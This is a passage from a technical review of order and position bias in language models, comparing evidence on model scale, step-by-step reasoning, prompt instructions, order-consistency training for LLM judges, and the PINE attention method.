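Counterbalancing and statistical correction deal with the order effect after the model has answered. It would be simpler to use a model whose answers don't depend on order. Newer models may be closer to this because they are larger or reason before they answer. Developers can also train a model to ignore order, or change the way it processes the options.

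### Larger models

The broadest test of size is *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026). It tested eight models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the knowledge test described earlier. It asked each question four times, with the correct answer in a different slot, A to D, each time. If order had no effect, a model would be equally accurate in all four runs, so the gap between its most and least accurate runs measures the bias.

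The models ranged from 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to 1.6 trillion. Some prompts asked for the answer directly and others asked the model to think step by step. Some also began with five solved examples. The gaps are in percentage points:

| Model | Direct | Direct, five examples | Step by step | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
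| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that scale substantially reduces the bias. The smallest model is clearly the worst, but among the larger models the bias in direct answers does not fall steadily with size. Qwen3-235B has nearly twice the gap of Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4 has five times the gap of the smaller DeepSeek-V3.2. Thinking step by step reduces the gap more reliably than scale does, though not for GPT-5.2, whose gap stays the same without examples in the prompt and grows with them.

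A model with a small gap in English can have a large one in another language. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. Qwen3-32B had a gap of 2.9 points in English and 29.5 in Arabic. The other languages had only 1,425 questions each, so chance could produce a gap of a point or two, but not gaps this large.

All these results come from models with thinking mode off. In thinking mode, a model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and Li and colleagues call such models nearly immune to position bias. They tested only two, both from DeepSeek. Without thinking, DeepSeek-V4's gaps were already only 1.5 to 3.4 points across the five languages, so there was little bias to remove. The evidence for this claim therefore comes mostly from DeepSeek-V3.2, whose accuracy varied less across the slots in thinking mode.

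### Why questions with right answers can hide the bias

As a model learns more, the accuracy gap between the two orders shrinks even if its bias stays the same, because the bias affects fewer answers. Suppose a model always picks the first option when it doesn't know the answer. If it knows 60% of the answers, it scores 100% when the correct option comes first and 60% when it comes second, a gap of 40 points. If it knows 90%, the gap is 10 points.

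Many questions about preferences have no such answer to crowd out the bias. Buchanan and Foster measured what difference this makes, using seven open-weight models and three kinds of portfolio pair. They asked about 1,260 pairs of each kind in both orders:

| Kind of pair | Average strength of preference, in log-odds | Same slot chosen in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| One portfolio has a higher return and lower risk | 6.1 | 0% |
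| One has a higher return but also higher risk | 4.2 | 14% |
| Equal according to the model's estimated utility | 1.8 | 42% |

A researcher who used only the first kind of pair would have found no order effect in any of the seven models. The second row also shows that the bias isn't confined to identical portfolios, as one of the paper's conclusions suggests. Even in the last row, the average preference of 1.8 would give the favoured portfolio an 86% chance of being chosen if order had no effect, so order bias probably masks a real preference in some of the locked pairs.

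Judging shows a similar pattern. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), models compared texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they were for students to understand. The verdicts that changed with the order of presentation were mostly on pairs ranked close together, although every judge was also inconsistent on a few pairs ranked far apart.

The MMLU results are therefore good evidence that the position of an option seldom changes a strong model's answer to a question it can otherwise answer correctly, but much weaker evidence about how position affects subjective choices, such as which of two jokes is funnier.

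### When thinking makes it worse

In the November 2026 audit by Mozo Quesada and colleagues, swapping the first two options changed Qwen3.5-9B's choice on 40% to 67% of questions with thinking on, depending on the category, and on 18% to 27% with thinking off. The difference was statistically significant in all eleven categories. The researchers conclude that the reasoning itself produces the instability.

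One reason for doubt is that more than half of the thinking model's replies reached the 4,096-token limit. According to the audit, the answer came before the cutoff in 99.9% of those replies. This is odd, because a model normally stops once it has given its letter.

The way the software extracted answers might explain it. The software removed the reasoning, then looked for a standalone letter. If the limit cut the reasoning off, the software may have taken a letter from the unfinished reasoning, perhaps even the English word "A". The same letter in both orders would then count as a flip. This error could also help explain why this model answered yes to nearly every question in the stereotype test, if "yes" was option A there. This is only a guess, but the researchers saved the start and end of every reply, so they could check how many of the cut replies had finished reasoning.

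Noise may also contribute, since the audit didn't repeat the thinking runs. Reasoning may also really make the bias worse, for example if the model starts with the first option and then builds a case for it.

Reasoning before answering doesn't always have this effect. gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, typically reasoned for about 200 tokens and changed its choice on only 2.5% to 6.4% of the same questions.

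Buchanan and Foster found a harmful effect in four small models. They asked each one to explain its reasoning before choosing a portfolio. The table converts their estimates into the chance of choosing the first of two equally attractive portfolios:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 93% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 59% | 82% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58% | 24% |

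Part of this increase could arise because models tend to be more certain of their choices after writing out an argument, which magnifies the effects of both content and slot. Dividing each bias by the model's sensitivity to content corrects for this. For Llama, being in the first slot had the same effect as about 4.5 extra percentage points of expected return without reasoning, and 14 with it. By this measure, the bias grew in all four models, by a factor of 1.6 to 3.2, so greater certainty can't be the whole explanation.

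Larger reasoning models are less biased than this as judges, but they are still biased. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first-slot rates of 21 judges were from 50% on MT-Bench. The distance ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen3-8B, and was generally smaller for frontier and reasoning models. The researchers had predicted that three thinking judges would all be within 5 points, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro was. DeepSeek-V3.2, which provides most of the evidence for near-immunity on MMLU, was one of the two that were not. The reasoning judges tested by Ebadian and colleagues also changed many verdicts when the order changed.

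Comparisons with older models can overstate the progress because many older tests measured only first-token probabilities. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shuffled the options in multiple-choice questions for four small models. The written answers were more stable than the first-token answers for three of the models and equally stable for the fourth. A reasoning model's answer is taken from its finished text, so part of its advantage over those older results may come from how the answers were measured.

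### Telling the model to ignore the order

The simplest remedy is to tell the judge in the prompt that the order of the responses should not influence its evaluation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this but gives no measurement of how well it works. The typical judge prompt described earlier already includes a similar instruction.

Padolsey's tests, described earlier, are the best evidence here. They found no reliable benefit, and in some set-ups the instruction made the bias worse.

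This isn't surprising, because the instruction doesn't specify the direction of the model's bias, and the model gets the options in only one order, so it can't check whether its verdict would change if they were swapped. If it does compensate, it may overcorrect. Anyone using such an instruction should test the same pairs with and without it, in both orders.

### Training on both orders

Unlike a single prompt, training can use the model's answers to both orders of the same pair. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers so that it becomes more likely to produce similar ones.

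The researchers made 22,000 pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. For ordinary user requests, a model wrote the worse answer by responding to an altered version of the request. For mathematics problems, the worse answer was one with the wrong result. The judge model was given each pair in both orders, and each time it wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict. To counter position bias, the researchers added a reward that the judge received only if it chose the better answer in both orders.

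This reward has a side effect on pairs that the judge can't assess. The table shows what three habits would earn on such pairs, assuming that length has nothing to do with quality:

| Habit | Average reward if each order counts separately | Average reward if both orders must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Always pick the first answer | 0.5 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always pick the longer answer | 0.5 | 0.5 |

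Rewarding each order separately gives the judge no reason to switch from favouring one position to guessing. The stricter reward makes guessing better than favouring a position, but it makes following an arbitrary rule about content better still. A judge trained with the stricter reward may therefore give consistent verdicts on pairs where it cannot tell which answer is better.

After training, the share of pairs that the 70-billion-parameter Llama judge got right in both orders rose from 48.6% to 60.0% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs. The share for the Qwen3-32B judge, which could already reason at length, rose only from 70.8% to 71.4%. This score also rises when a judge gets better at telling answers apart, so the gains don't directly measure reduced bias.

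Many verdicts still changed with the order on another test, which checks judges on questions with verifiable answers:

| Judge | Accuracy in each order | Right in both orders | Verdict flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1-Llama-70B | 72.9%, 72.3% | 61.2% | 21.9% |
| J1-Qwen-32B | 74.6%, 74.2% | 65.2% | 14.5% |
| J1-Qwen-32B-MultiTask | 76.8%, 76.2% | 67.0% | 17.0% |

The nearly equal accuracies don't show that the bias is gone. The researchers put each pair in a random order and then reversed it, so the better answer came first about half the time in both runs. A judge that always picked the first answer would therefore also score about the same in each. Some of the flips may be noise, since the judges write new reasoning every time.

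Whitehouse and colleagues also trained judges to score one answer at a time, which removes the slots. These judges' accuracy was about 4 points higher than that of the paired judges when the paired judges had to be right in both orders, but they gave the two answers equal scores on 10.5% to 13.7% of pairs. If a coin toss settled those ties, their accuracy would be within about 1.5 points of the paired judges' accuracy in a single order. Scoring answers separately therefore did little harm to accuracy here, whereas it clearly reduced accuracy in the test with planted flaws.

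A simpler approach is to randomise the order of the answers during training. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) did this for a judge, Rubric-ARM, whose results stayed stable when the order was reversed. An older judge, RRM-7B, scored 75.8% on one test with the answers in one order and 29.6% with them in the other.

### Consistent but wrong

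A developer could also reward a judge for giving the same verdict in both orders, whether or not the verdict is right, but this risks favouring a less accurate judge. On *FormalRewardBench* (2026), which tests whether judges can tell correct mathematical proofs from incorrect ones, such a reward would favour Qwen2.5-Math-7B over Claude Opus 4.5. The Qwen model gave the same verdict in both orders on 98.4% of pairs and was right on none of them. Claude Opus 4.5 was right 85.0% of the time when the correct proof came first and 69.7% when it came second.

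A score of zero is surprising because even random guessing would get some pairs right. The Qwen model may be choosing proofs by some feature that the incorrect ones share. Whatever the reason, it has almost no order effect but is useless as a judge.

Preferences make this harder, because there is no right answer to reward. Buchanan and Foster trained a model with a penalty that targets the order effect directly. Let d be the model's preference for X over Y in log-odds, and let b be the bonus for coming first. The log-odds of answering A are

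X first: d + b

Y first: −d + b

The two add up to 2b, so penalising any sum other than zero pushes b towards zero without constraining d. They also penalised any preference between identical portfolios. One model trained with these penalties chose the first option 49.9% of the time, compared with 57.3% for an earlier version trained without them, although they also changed other training settings.

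However, they also trained the model towards a risk attitude they had chosen in advance, so its choices afterwards reflect that target. Using only the order penalty would avoid this, but training could still shift d by accident. A researcher who wants to know what the original model preferred should estimate d from both orders before training, then check afterwards that it hasn't changed.

Training that doesn't target order has mixed results. Nimble-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained to reply with a single letter, flipped on 13% to 25% of the audit's questions. The original flipped on 40% to 67% with thinking on and 18% to 27% with thinking off, so most of the improvement probably comes from skipping the reasoning. Similar training made a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model flip more often.

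### PINE: replacing the prompt's order

Training can weaken an order effect but can't guarantee that it is gone. A change to the attention calculation can, because causal attention and position encodings are the only parts of the model that treat the two slots differently. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, changed both in a method called PINE, which needs no training. For the money and the car, it works as follows:

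1. The model processes the question before the options as usual.
2. The tokens of each option can attend to the other option, so the money's vectors can now reflect the car as well as the reverse. Within an option, tokens still attend only to earlier tokens, which preserves the word order.
3. While the model updates an option's tokens, PINE gives that option the later position and the other option the earlier one, wherever they appear in the prompt.
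4. For each token after the options, including the one that produces the answer, PINE measures how strongly the token attends to each option before any position encoding. It averages over the option's length, so a longer text gets no automatic advantage. The option that receives more attention gets the closer position.
5. The model computes its attention with these new positions, and repeats the procedure in every layer and attention head.

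The proof that PINE is order-invariant goes layer by layer. The vectors entering the first layer don't depend on the order of the options. If a layer receives the same vectors for both orders, PINE assigns them the same positions and the layer produces the same result. The final answer is therefore the same too.

The guarantee covers the positions of the responses but not their labels. In the paper's illustration, each response keeps its letter when it moves. Swapping the letters as well changes the text of each option, so the proof no longer applies and a model could still favour the letter A.

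On RewardBench, a test for judges, the largest gains came from pairs about reasoning problems. The table gives the accuracy of five models, with the average of the two fixed orders added:

| Model | Better answer first | Better answer second | Average | Random order | With PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 73.2% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
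| Qwen1.5 72B | 83.0% | 68.7% | 75.9% | 68.2% | 69.0% |
| Qwen1.5 110B | 90.0% | 73.0% | 81.5% | 78.0% | 86.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 93.7% | 76.0% | 84.9% | 85.5% | 91.3% |

The paper reports gains of 8 to 10 points in most cases, measured against the random order. That comparison probably overstates the gains. A random order should score close to the average of the two fixed orders, but for three of these models it scored below both. Measured against that average, Llama 3 8B gained almost nothing, three models gained about 4 to 6 points, and Qwen1.5 72B lost about 7. Across all of RewardBench, most of the published gains were 1 to 3 points, and Qwen1.5 72B lost a point.

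PINE took about twice as long as normal on these pairs, and eight times as long when a model had to answer a question from 20 documents. The researchers hadn't optimised the code, so these times could fall. For pairs, asking in both orders takes about as long as PINE, works with any model and shows which choices depend on the order. PINE requires access to the model's internals, and it returns a single verdict even when the unmodified model's choice would depend on the order. It is therefore more useful for running a model as a judge than for finding out what an existing model prefers.

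### Von: a guarantee that covers only the options

Von, the small decision model mentioned earlier, is order-invariant by design. In the audit, it never changed its choice when the options swapped places, in any of the eleven categories. Clef also scores all the options in a single pass, but it changed its choice on 5% to 10% of questions, so single-pass scoring alone isn't enough to make a model order-invariant.

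On yes-or-no questions, Von does have an order effect. Asked whether the first of two sentences was more stereotypical than the second, it identified the stereotypical sentence with probability 0.434 when that sentence came first and 0.586 when it came second. The difference of 0.152 means Von favours either the second sentence or the answer "no".

The likely reason is that the sentences were in the input text rather than among the options, and Von's design treats only the options as interchangeable. The guarantee should apply to the sentences if the question asks which of the two is more stereotypical and each sentence is an option.
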